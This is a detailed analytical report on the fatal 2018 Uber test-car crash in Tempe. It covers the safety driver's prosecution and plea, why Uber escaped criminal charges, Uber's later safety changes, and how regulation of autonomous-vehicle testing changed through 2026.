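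Macrae collected 48 public documents about the crash: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled the failures they described, then compared and grouped the labels until the categories were consistent. He identified 24 patterns in five groups, covering the system's structure, the organisation, the technology, the company's knowledge of its own system, and its culture.

Two of the patterns concern the safety driver's job. "Vigilance dependencies" are parts of a system that work only if a person pays attention from moment to moment. "Presumptive reliability" is the belief that people can do this for long periods with little support or checking. Macrae argues that the two reinforced each other at Uber. The company built its tests around human vigilance because it believed people could sustain it, and nobody challenged that belief because the company had so little safety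 expertise. This account describes the managers' mistake more accurately than Landsberg's "complacency" does.

Macrae also found material in the press reports on Uber's motives that the board did not explore. According to these reports, Uber introduced passenger-comfort targets in November 2017 that allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. This is compatible with Uber's explanation about false alarms, since braking hard for a false alarm also makes a ride uncomfortable. The reports also suggest that a focus on miles driven contributed to the move to one person per car. Uber later acknowledged that counting miles could create "perverse incentives".

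Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on one crash and partly on disputed press accounts. He does not rank the 24 patterns or test whether removing any of them would have prevented Herzberg's death. None of them covers the safety driver's own conduct. He mentions her phone in his summary of the crash but does not include it among his sources of risk, so the framework can explain why Uber was so vulnerable to an inattentive driver, but not how responsible she was for her inattention.

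## The criminal case against the safety driver, 2018 to 2023

The NTSB could determine why Elaine Herzberg died, but only prosecutors could bring criminal charges. They charged Vasquez two and a half years after the crash and reached a plea agreement with her almost three years after that.

At first the police did not expect a criminal case. Lauren Smiley's Wired feature *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes an officer telling Vasquez on the night of the crash that the matter could "go criminal" but that he didn't foresee it. The next day the police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a human was driving, and that Uber was probably not at fault. By the end of that day her officers had a warrant for any phone Vasquez had carried in the car, with vehicular manslaughter named as the suspected crime.

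Two nights after the crash, officers collected two phones from Vasquez. They found no calls or texts in the minutes before the impact, so they sent warrants to Netflix, YouTube and Hulu. In late May, Hulu's lawyers reported that her personal phone had streamed an episode of the talent show *The Voice* from 9.16 p.m. until a minute after the crash. In June the police made their case file public and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

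Uber took part in the investigation from the start. Its employees helped the police find the right footage and downloaded the car's data while officers stood by. Three days after the crash, they told police and federal investigators that the software had recognised Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. The police needed Uber's help because nobody else could read its data. But the main evidence against Vasquez did not depend on Uber's account, because officers had seized the camera's memory card before dawn and the streaming record came from Hulu.

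A technical program manager at Uber phoned the lead detective and talked for 48 minutes. He warned that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, and called Uber "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". According to Vasquez's lawyers, he offered supporting documents, but the detective never asked for them.

### The police calculation

The police concluded that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road. Her lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, set out and challenged the figures behind this claim in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, filed in July 2021.

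Detective Kasey Marsland assumed that a driver would notice Herzberg from 143 feet away, a cautious figure given that an officer had spotted a stand-in from 637 feet. He estimated the car's speed at 43.5 mph (63.8 feet per second) and its braking distance at 68.5 feet. A driver who reacted in half a second would travel 32 feet before braking and stop about 42 feet short of her.

Marsland's report gave the average person's reaction time as 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, and he told the grand jury that he always used the highest value. According to the motion, he had instead used half a second, a faster time that he had estimated from Vasquez's eye movements in the video. He had also calculated that with a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph, but he did not mention this result.

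The same arithmetic gives these results:

| Distance at which the driver notices Herzberg | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 feet (police) | 0.5 seconds | Stops about 42 feet short |
| 143 feet (police) | 1.25 seconds | Reaches her path at about 12 mph |
| 243 feet (NTSB) | 1.25 seconds | Stops about 95 feet short |

The defence was therefore right about the reaction time, but wrong that the NTSB's figures would have helped Vasquez. Using 243 feet in Marsland's method leads to the same conclusion by a wider margin, although Kratter and Morrison wrote that it would lead to "a completely different conclusion".

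Even the 12 mph result helps Vasquez less than it seems to, because it treats Herzberg as standing still. In that scenario the car would have arrived about half a second later than it did. At the walking speed the police calculated, she would have covered another two and a half feet by then, and Marsland told the grand jury that Herzberg needed only a foot and a half to clear the car.

If the motion quotes the transcript fairly, the grand jurors heard a misleading answer about reaction time. The police were still right that an attentive driver could probably have avoided hitting Herzberg. Visual Expert objects that the police ignored research showing that people supervising automation perform worse than people driving. That is a fair criticism of their method, but the NTSB's starting distance leaves a safety driver a second or more to hesitate and still avoid her.

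### Why Uber faced no charge

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided whom to charge. It had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, replied in a one-page letter on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she did not explain why.

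One likely reason Uber was not charged is that Arizona law makes it hard to convict a company of a serious crime. Prosecutors generally have to show that its directors or senior managers committed the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Managers decided to remove the second person from each car, but it would have been difficult to prove that a particular manager knew how dangerous this was. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. However, Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives was already public, so there was at least some evidence of what they knew.

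Polk made no decision about Vasquez. She thought the collision video probably did not accurately show what had happened, and advised the police to have an expert determine what someone in the driver's seat would or should have seen. This was sensible, because the video looks much darker than the road did to investigators. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* describes a lighting report, reviewed by the police, that put visibility at up to 1,700 feet even without headlights. That figure can only be theoretical, because the car came out of a curve 243 feet before the crash site.

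Polk returned the case to Maricopa County, reasoning that clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. But Vasquez's most obvious defence was to blame Uber, and the office that would have to rebut it had been Uber's partner.

### The charge and what the state had to prove

In August 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors took their evidence to a grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's side and decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The grand jury indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide, and prosecutors announced the indictment on 15 September. She pleaded not guilty, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). Because the charge included the use of a dangerous instrument, she faced four to eight years in prison.

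The three offences that came up during the case differ in the mental state they require and in whether the defendant's conduct must have caused a death.

| Offence in Arizona | State of mind | Result required | Role in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Reckless: knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Caused a death | Police investigated it; prosecutors did not charge it |
| Negligent homicide | Criminally negligent: failed to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Caused a death | Charge of 2020 |
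| Endangerment | Reckless | Put someone at substantial risk of imminent death or injury | Guilty plea of 2023 |

Negligent homicide requires more than ordinary carelessness. The failure to notice the risk must be a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and much of the dispute was about what "the same situation" meant.

The county attorney, Allister Adel, treated the case as distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance in our community", Voice Media Group reported. Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury should have compared Vasquez with other people supervising an automated car, not with ordinary drivers. They then cited the NTSB's finding that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, and argued that typical behavior could not be a gross deviation.

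The first half of this argument is convincing. A person watching an automated car does a different job from a driver, and the grand jury needed to know that. But the comparison may not help Vasquez, because a safety driver has been trained to watch the road and has little else to do.

The second half fails because common behaviour can still be unreasonable. Many drivers speed past schools, and a court can still find that each of them took an unacceptable risk. Her former colleagues also didn't all see her behaviour as normal. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for photographing an aircraft's trail from a test car, told Wired that her conduct went "above and beyond not doing your job". He said this after someone had died, and he had reason to make his own offence look small, but his view is at least some evidence of what safety drivers expected of one another.

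The state also had to prove that Vasquez caused the death. In Arizona this means showing, among other things, that Herzberg would not have died if Vasquez had behaved differently. Uber's decisions and Herzberg's decision to cross there may also meet this test, but that doesn't clear Vasquez, since a death can have several such causes.

### Which phone she was looking at

The police and the NTSB believed that Vasquez was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming *The Voice*. Kratter and Morrison said that she was only listening to the programme, which Uber allowed, and was looking at a different phone for work.

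Both of her phones were made by LG. The work phone had a black case and the personal one a metallic gold case. The police found Hulu only on the gold phone. The defence argued that:

- the interior video shows Vasquez putting a black phone near her right knee before the drive, and Marsland himself had noted a black case;
- after the crash, the video shows her taking the gold phone from what looks like the front passenger seat to make calls;
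- Uber required safety drivers to follow messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat application, and reprimanded those who did not reply promptly.

The first two points are about what anyone can see in a recording, so the prosecution could easily have answered them if they were wrong, but it chose not to. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) quotes the prosecutors' reply, which called this an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez was free to present at trial. The reply was procedurally legitimate, but it doesn't explain how she could have watched Hulu on a phone that didn't have it.

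The defence account also has problems. When officers came for the phones, Vasquez first told them that only her work phone had been in the car. In April 2018 she told NTSB investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse behind her and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at the dashboard tablet before the crash. Three years later, her lawyers placed the work phone by her knee and the personal phone on the passenger seat, and said that she was reading messages. The accounts differ on where her phones were, which a frightened person may well misremember, but also on what she was looking at.

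Vasquez's glances don't fit the defence account well either. According to the motion, Uber let safety drivers look away for up to five seconds at a time for work. She once looked down for more than 26 seconds, and she spent about a third of the drive looking down. The motion doesn't match any of those glances to a message. It says the police's 2018 software probably couldn't recover Slack messages from a phone, but Slack or Uber might have had records of when they were sent. Those times would have been a much better test of the defence account than her expression. The police thought she smirked or laughed while looking down, but she could have done that while listening to the programme.

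On balance, the defence raised a serious doubt about which phone lay near the driver's knee, but it did much less to show that she was working whenever she looked at it. Even if she was working, she looked away from the road for far longer than her instructions allowed.

### What the grand jury did not hear

The July 2021 motion asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. Kratter and Morrison argued that the jurors had not heard about automation complacency, the NTSB's report, the program manager's call or Uber's removal of the second person from its cars. They also said the prosecutor had not instructed the jurors on the law of causation.

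Some of the omissions look important. The jurors' questions to Marsland took up half of the 50-page transcript. If he did leave out the second person, the jurors were judging Vasquez without knowing that Uber had until recently considered her job a two-person job.

The defence also claimed that Uber had told its safety drivers that Volvo's emergency braking was always on, although it switched off when Uber's automation was engaged. If Vasquez believed this, she had some reason to think the car would brake for a pedestrian even if Uber's software failed. That would make her trust in the car more understandable, but it still would not have been safe to stop watching.

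The program manager made the most serious allegations against Uber, which became public through the defence's summary of his call and were never tested at trial. He said that other safety drivers had fallen asleep in the cars. He also said that Bosch, which made the steering system, had required an alert for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber built it and then removed it. He said he had suggested ways to keep drivers attentive two years before the crash, but Uber rejected them because of how they might look. If the documents he offered confirm this, Uber understood the problem long before Herzberg died.

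The motion also overstates its case in places. It says Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns because it appears ninth and tenth in the list of findings. The board did not rank those findings, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The motion also quotes Marsland as saying that he had not looked into the technology because most people don't have it, but a footnote acknowledges that he was talking about Volvo's equipment.

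The judge denied the motion, which was about whether the grand jury had received a fair presentation, and this allowed the case to go ahead. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* quotes the county attorney's office as saying that the ruling had settled the defence's complaints, but the ruling did not decide what Vasquez had been looking at.

### The plea

The case never reached trial. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

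She pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which the court could later class as either a felony or a misdemeanour. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, explains that completing probation would make her eligible for the misdemeanour classification. Her three years of probation were due to end in July 2026, unless the court shortened or extended them.

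Endangerment does not fit the argument about complacency well. It is the lesser crime because the state does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, but it requires recklessness, a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence. Recklessness means noticing a danger and carrying on, and a person who has grown complacent may not notice the danger. On paper, Vasquez therefore admitted to more awareness of the risk than the original charge required. But plea agreements are compromises, and lawyers often choose an offence for its sentence, so the plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

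Both sides had good reason to avoid a trial. Prosecutors would have had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt five years after the crash, while the defence read out the NTSB's criticism of Uber and showed jurors a black phone and a gold one. Vasquez's lawyers would have had to explain the video and her changing accounts. If convicted, she faced at least four years in prison. Vasquez is a transgender woman, and Arizona had housed her with men when she was previously in prison. She told Wired that she was repeatedly sexually assaulted there.

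### Who paid Herzberg's family

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood, ten days after the crash. Wood told Wired that the settlement was in the low millions of dollars. Uber settled with Herzberg's parents and son some months later.

Kratter and Morrison suggest that Uber paid quickly to avoid having to hand over documents in a lawsuit. They offer no direct evidence, and companies often settle quickly when they are likely to lose. Because of the settlements, Uber never had to defend its testing programme against the family in court.

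Herzberg's daughter also sued the state of Arizona for negligence. The state argued that Uber was "vicariously liable", meaning that an employer must pay for harm its employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The court dismissed the case. Employers are rarely liable in this way under criminal law, which helps explain how Uber could pay compensation for the death while only Vasquez faced prison.

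### Responsibility in other cases

The closest American comparison is the prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad, a private Tesla owner. In December 2019 his car left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. California prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023, a few weeks before Vasquez's plea.

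Riad's legal position was simpler because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and its user remains the driver. Unlike Vasquez, he had no employer to share the blame. Her training, however, gave her less excuse than he had for not knowing the risk.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company is responsible for the car's driving instead, and it commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need. The offence is more serious if someone dies as a result.

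The Act would not have protected Vasquez. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene, and Uber's car needed someone to do that. A British safety driver testing a similar prototype would still be responsible for watching the road.

American prosecutors have since pursued a self-driving company for dishonesty rather than for a crash. In November 2024, the Justice Department announced that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had admitted giving federal investigators a false report about a car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. The car had no safety driver who could have been charged.

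### Whether Vasquez took the blame for others

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

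Uber told investigators within three days that avoiding Herzberg was Vasquez's job. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although she had not written the software, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking or decided that one person per car was enough. Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's safety drivers in Tempe, told Wired that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about having only one person in each car.

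The opposing view is that watching a show at the wheel of a test car is wrong whatever the employer has done. Vasquez did not need to understand the software to know this. Uber had told her not to use her phone, and her job was to supervise the car, so she knew it was unfinished. The law journal post questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond "instantly" in such a situation, but she would have had several seconds if she had been watching the road.

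These views are compatible, because a person can deserve some of the blame without deserving all of it. Adam Caplinger, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. His managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing. He and Beltran both told Wired that they would not have taken their photos with a second person beside them. They may be making excuses, but working alone plausibly led more safety drivers to use their phones. Uber is responsible for making that more likely, though each driver is still responsible for picking up the phone.

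Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and assigned the rest to the driver. A criminal court must either convict or acquit a defendant, and can consider other people's failures mainly at sentencing. Vasquez's probation may reflect Uber's share of the blame, but it did not penalize Uber.

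The two views conflict only if the defence was right about the phone. If Vasquez was reading messages that Uber required her to read, Uber had given her a second task that took her eyes off the road, and Elish's description fits her almost completely, though she would still have to account for the 26-second glance. If she was watching *The Voice*, she made a dangerous choice of her own, and the injustice is mainly that nobody else was held accountable for their dangerous choices.

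## Changes to test driving and its regulation after the crash

Uber put its test cars back on a public road on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, but on a much smaller scale. The cars drove a one-mile loop near Uber ATG's headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had reviewed its testing, paid outsiders to review it, and heard from NTSB investigators about the problems they were finding.

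### What Uber changed

Most of the changes that the NTSB lists answer a particular failure in Tempe.

| Before the crash | From December 2018 | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One safety driver, who also made notes on the tablet | Two people, with the passenger making the notes and watching the road as well | Nobody else was there to notice a hazard or a phone |
| Camera footage that managers seldom watched | A camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and reports it to a supervisor | Uber could check on its drivers but rarely did |
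| Up to ten hours' driving, with a break after four and a half | Up to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two | Long, monotonous watches |
| Volvo's collision warning and AEB off under computer control | Both on at all times | No independent system could brake |
| Action suppression, and no hard braking when a collision was unavoidable | Immediate emergency braking, even if it can only soften the impact | The car held back its brakes for a driver who wasn't looking |
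| Tracking history dropped whenever a label changed | History kept, and crossing away from a crosswalk treated as a possible goal | The software never predicted that Herzberg would cross |
| The head of operations doubled as safety manager | A separate safety department with an experienced head | The person who kept the cars running also judged the risks |

Uber also began testing its safety drivers for drugs regularly, wrote a fatigue policy, and had drivers sign the phone ban as a separate document. New safety drivers had at least 30 hours of instruction before operating a car, and existing ones had to complete 30 more. The course covered distraction, fatigue and how the two people in the car should talk to each other. These changes matter less, because neither drugs nor ignorance of the rules caused the crash. Uber also let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop,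 which might have mattered more. Before the crash, Robbie Miller had raised his concerns by emailing seven executives and lawyers.

How much the chime would have helped in Tempe depends on how long "several seconds" is. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before the impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her enough time to brake, but one after five would have sounded just as she was looking up anyway. Sixteen of her 23 glances in the last three minutes were shorter than three seconds and might not have set it off. The report to a supervisor probably matters more, because her 26.5-second look came more than 23 minutes before the crash, and she would have triggered reports on earlier shifts too if she behaved the same way then.

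Uber raised the software's jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which let the car reach its old braking limit of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the car in Tempe had braked this way as soon as the software detected the emergency, without the one-second wait, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 23 mph instead of about 35 mph with the old jerk limit. The new path prediction and Volvo's braking were therefore more valuable changes.

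Uber told investigators that removing action suppression, the wait before hard braking, had not caused more false alarms. The company shortened the wait in stages before dropping it. But this result comes from a short loop at 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, which leaves time for the software to check again before braking hard. The result doesn't establish that the software would have worked without the wait at the speeds Uber drove in Tempe.

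These changes left Uber with less test data. In 2017, by contrast, it had cut its crews to run more cars. The NTSB thought the new approach to safety culture might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it wrote in its findings only that the changes "begin" to address what had gone wrong.

### Uber's exit and its return through partners

In May 2019 Uber ATG told the NTSB that its new safety management system would take four to five years to complete, but in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer. Nobody knows whether the reforms would have lasted if Uber had tried to expand testing again, partly because keeping two people in every car costs much more across a large fleet than on a one-mile loop.

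Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*, published in June 2026, attributes Uber's exit from the self-driving business to the crash. The crash surely contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Uber had been testing again for two years when it sold the business.

Uber has since returned to self-driving by paying other companies to build the cars. According to Carscoops, it has reportedly put $500 million into Nuro, a developer that began with small delivery vehicles, and committed another $500 million to the carmaker Lucid. Nuro's software is to drive Lucid's cars as robotaxis. Uber has also promised the electric carmaker Rivian up to $1.25 billion through 2031 for a separate fleet of up to 50,000 vehicles, with the first 10,000 due from 2028.

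Part of the money for Nuro reportedly depends on meeting targets, including testing cars without a safety driver. Such a target can encourage a developer to improve its software, but also to remove the driver before the software is ready. The published accounts don't explain what evidence Nuro must produce before removing the driver. Uber now influences testing mainly through its contracts and investments, whereas in Tempe it hired and supervised the drivers itself.

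### Guidance for companies that employ safety drivers

Before the crash, Uber could have followed SAE International's road-testing guidelines, J3018, first issued in March 2015. The guidelines are written for tests supervised by a person in the car, and cover how to train and oversee that person. They also recommend that companies move gradually from simple routes to harder ones, and cover when the driver or the system should switch off the automation. The NTSB described their level of detail as intermediate and noted that they set no performance criteria. SAE revised the guidelines in 2020.

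In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers. In Britain, the government has a code of practice for trials, and the British Standards Institution published a guide for safety operators, PAS 1884, in 2021. The government code allows safety drivers to supervise from outside the vehicle if they are ready and able to take control.

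These documents are all advisory. Ignoring them is not in itself illegal, although it could count against a company in court. Another standard, UL 4600, helps developers argue that a finished Level 4 or 5 system is safe. When the NTSB published its report, UL 4600 was still awaiting approval, and the board did not expect it to include comprehensive guidance for testing.

Pennsylvania had no guidance on automated vehicle testing when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before March 2018. The state's transportation department published *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* in July 2018, and members of the task force that worked on it told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced it.

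An applicant had to describe its vehicles and drivers, confirm that it met 12 safety criteria, and submit either a risk management plan or the safety report that NHTSA invites developers to write. It needed measures against fatigue and inattention, and a training plan that covered driving, spotting hazards and understanding the automation. It also had to test in simulation and on a closed course first.

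The table compares Pennsylvania's approach with the rules in Arizona and California at the end of 2019, for cars with a person inside.

| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application before testing | None | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Training of safety drivers | No special requirement | Specialised training | A plan covering driving, hazards and the system |
| Attention to the road | Ordinary traffic law | Must actively monitor the car | Must actively monitor, with company measures against fatigue and inattention |
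| Number of people | One | One | Two above 25 mph, or one with enhanced training |

Pennsylvania's guidance addressed the problems in Tempe most directly, but it still allowed a company to apply to test with one person per car at 45 mph, as Uber had in Tempe, if it had a plan for enhanced driver training. Better driving skills would not have helped Vasquez. Every developer testing in the state in late 2019 used two people per car, including Uber on its 25 mph loop, although the guidance did not call for a second person at that speed.

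California had separate permits for three uses of self-driving cars. By January 2019, it had approved 62 permits for testing with a person in the car, one for testing an empty car, and none for public use. A company testing an empty car had to monitor it remotely and do extensive trials in conditions that closely resembled those on the planned route.

California also required companies to report how often their automation disengaged. The NTSB, citing a 2019 paper by Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, wrote that this could lead a developer to improve its figures by setting its software to keep control for longer in doubtful situations.

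Arizona changed little about how it regulated test driving. In October 2018 its governor ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and advise on policy. But when the NTSB reported in November 2019, any company other than Uber could still test in the state just as Uber had in March 2018.

### What became of the six recommendations

The NTSB numbered its Tempe recommendations H-19-47 to H-19-52. It tracks each recommendation until it is closed, and labels the recipient's response acceptable or unacceptable. The table shows the status of the four that were still open in April 2026.

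| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risk and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
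| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell all states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed in December 2020, acceptable action |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The two closed recommendations show less progress than their status suggests. The association represents state officials but can't make rules for them, so it could satisfy the board by passing the recommendation on. The last recommendation was still open when its recipient, Uber ATG, lost its independence. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer had acquired the company.

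States responded unevenly. In 2019 the NTSB counted 40 states with a policy on automated driving, but only 29 whose policies covered testing. By February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. That total includes laws on any aspect of the subject, so it isn't evidence of much progress on testing. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated in April 2026, still reports that many states don't require developers to manage the risks of testing.

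The same page lists Arizona as not having responded, more than six years after the board wrote to it. The board had named the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in Herzberg's death, so Arizona's failure to reply is hard to excuse, even if it disagrees with the proposals.

### NHTSA's refusal

Since 2017, NHTSA had invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" on 12 topics, such as how a car detects objects and what it does when something fails. Uber ATG submitted one in November 2018, a few weeks before it resumed testing. By the time of the NTSB's report a year later, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

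Some of the reports were detailed, but others "read like marketing brochures", the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic complained, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). The board member Jennifer Homendy suggested that NHTSA rename its guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, to "A Vision For Lax Safety". The guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether driver monitoring would be "reasonable and appropriate".

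In its letter of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and it called the voluntary approach the "best and quickest" way to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to revisit the recommendations once understanding had improved. It asked the board to classify its response as acceptable, but the board classified it as unacceptable.

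NHTSA later proposed a broader framework for the safety of automated driving and invited comments. In its reply, the NTSB (2021) challenged the agency's belief that companies analyse risks rigorously before they test on public roads, calling it "probably unrealistic". Besides Tempe, it cited a driverless shuttle that had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of service. The shuttle's operator, Keolis, had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control. The attendant was paying attention, but he couldn't easily reach the manual controller.

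Keolis had to file that declaration to import the shuttle, so the case is a weak argument for merely requiring reports and a much better one for checking them.

The voluntary system has grown slowly. The Congressional Research Service counts 33 companies that had submitted self-assessments by March 2026, and 24 of the assessments were publicly available. NHTSA also started AV TEST, a voluntary programme for sharing information about where companies are testing, but the NTSB complained that developers largely ignored the programme's guidelines on what to report.

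### Federal rules from 2021 to 2026

NHTSA's main compulsory measure since the crash is its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or a Level 2 assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency amended the order later in 2021, in 2023 and in April 2025. The 2025 amendment gave companies longer to report some incidents and changed which ones they had to report. As of March 2026, the order was due to expire later that year, and NHTSA was drafting a permanent rule.

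Crash reports can reveal a pattern of failures that no single company would publicise. But the order does not cover any mistake that a safety driver corrects in time. Crash reports would also not have revealed in 2017 that Uber was cutting the number of people in each car.

In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national program for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Companies that NHTSA accepted would give the agency more information, and in exchange they might receive exemptions from safety standards written for human drivers.

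NACTO, an association of city transport officials, supported the extra reporting, which would include how many vehicles rely on "fallback drivers", its term for safety drivers. TTD, a federation of transport unions, objected that a voluntary programme amounts to asking manufacturers to regulate themselves. NHTSA was still considering comments in March 2026.

Such a scheme would attract a company that wants to build cars without steering wheels, because it needs an exemption from federal standards. Uber didn't need one in 2018 because its converted Volvos already met those standards. A company with ordinary cars and poorly supervised safety drivers would gain least from volunteering.

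NHTSA also told Congress that it planned to withdraw its 2018 proposal for a national pilot programme to monitor tests of highly automated cars. The Congressional Research Service lists 11 regulatory actions on automated vehicles. NHTSA had completed one of them by March 2026, a 2022 rule on protecting occupants.

Several of the newer proposals would remove obstacles for cars without manual controls. They cover gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights, and Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports another that would end the brake pedal requirement. NHTSA can meanwhile exempt up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles per manufacturer each year. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026, and in September Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption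 process.

In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous cars behave in traffic. Such rules could reduce the number of mistakes a safety driver has to catch, but they would not by themselves govern how a company trains or supervises the driver who must catch the remaining mistakes.

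The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in its 2017–18 session, but the bill never became law, and members introduced a new version in February 2026. Other recent bills would require more safety data or make companies define the conditions in which their cars can operate. Versions of the SELF DRIVE Act would also limit what states can regulate. Existing law prevents a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers.

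In 2026, the NTSB also recommended (H-26-4) that NHTSA require driver monitoring in new passenger cars with Level 2 assistance, a category that excludes test cars like Uber's. The system should warn drivers about long glances away from the road and about many short ones that add up over time. Vasquez's glances in the three minutes before the crash were much like this. As of April 2026, the NTSB's page still listed no federal requirement for managing the risks of testing automated vehicles on public roads.

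### Whether companies should need approval to test

The day after the NTSB adopted its report, Sumwalt, then its chairman, argued to the Senate that review should be mandatory. He said developers need safeguards when they test an unfinished system among the public. The usual division of work between NHTSA and the states may not suit test cars, he argued, because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is driving. A federal evaluation would set a minimum standard and give states a basis for deciding whether to allow a test.

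NHTSA's objection is serious because an official can't reliably approve software without an agreed way to measure whether it is good enough. The NTSB itself accepted that it would be hard to devise a standard test of how well a car perceives its surroundings. Approval could also give the public false confidence. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who think differing state rules already make it harder to deploy automated vehicles, and a badly designed permit would add to the delay without making anyone safer.

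But this objection applies mostly to the software. Even without a measure of machine perception, officials can ask how many people will be in the car, how long they will work, who will notice if they stop watching, and whether the car's factory-fitted braking will stay on. TTD argues instead that the lack of agreed benchmarks makes enforceable standards more urgent. That is the stronger position for the human side of testing, because the person supervising the software matters more when its reliability is less certain.

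Pennsylvania's experience gives this view some support. All six companies that had applied by late 2019 had to provide more documents or explanations before they got a permit, so the reviewers evidently found things to question without a national consensus. Whether their questions made the tests safer is unknown. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured the effect of state rules on safety, and it did not claim that Pennsylvania or California had found the best approach.

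An official who reviewed only Uber's plans might well have missed the company's problems, because its rules would have looked respectable in an application. To find them, the official would have had to ask for records of how Uber enforced those rules.

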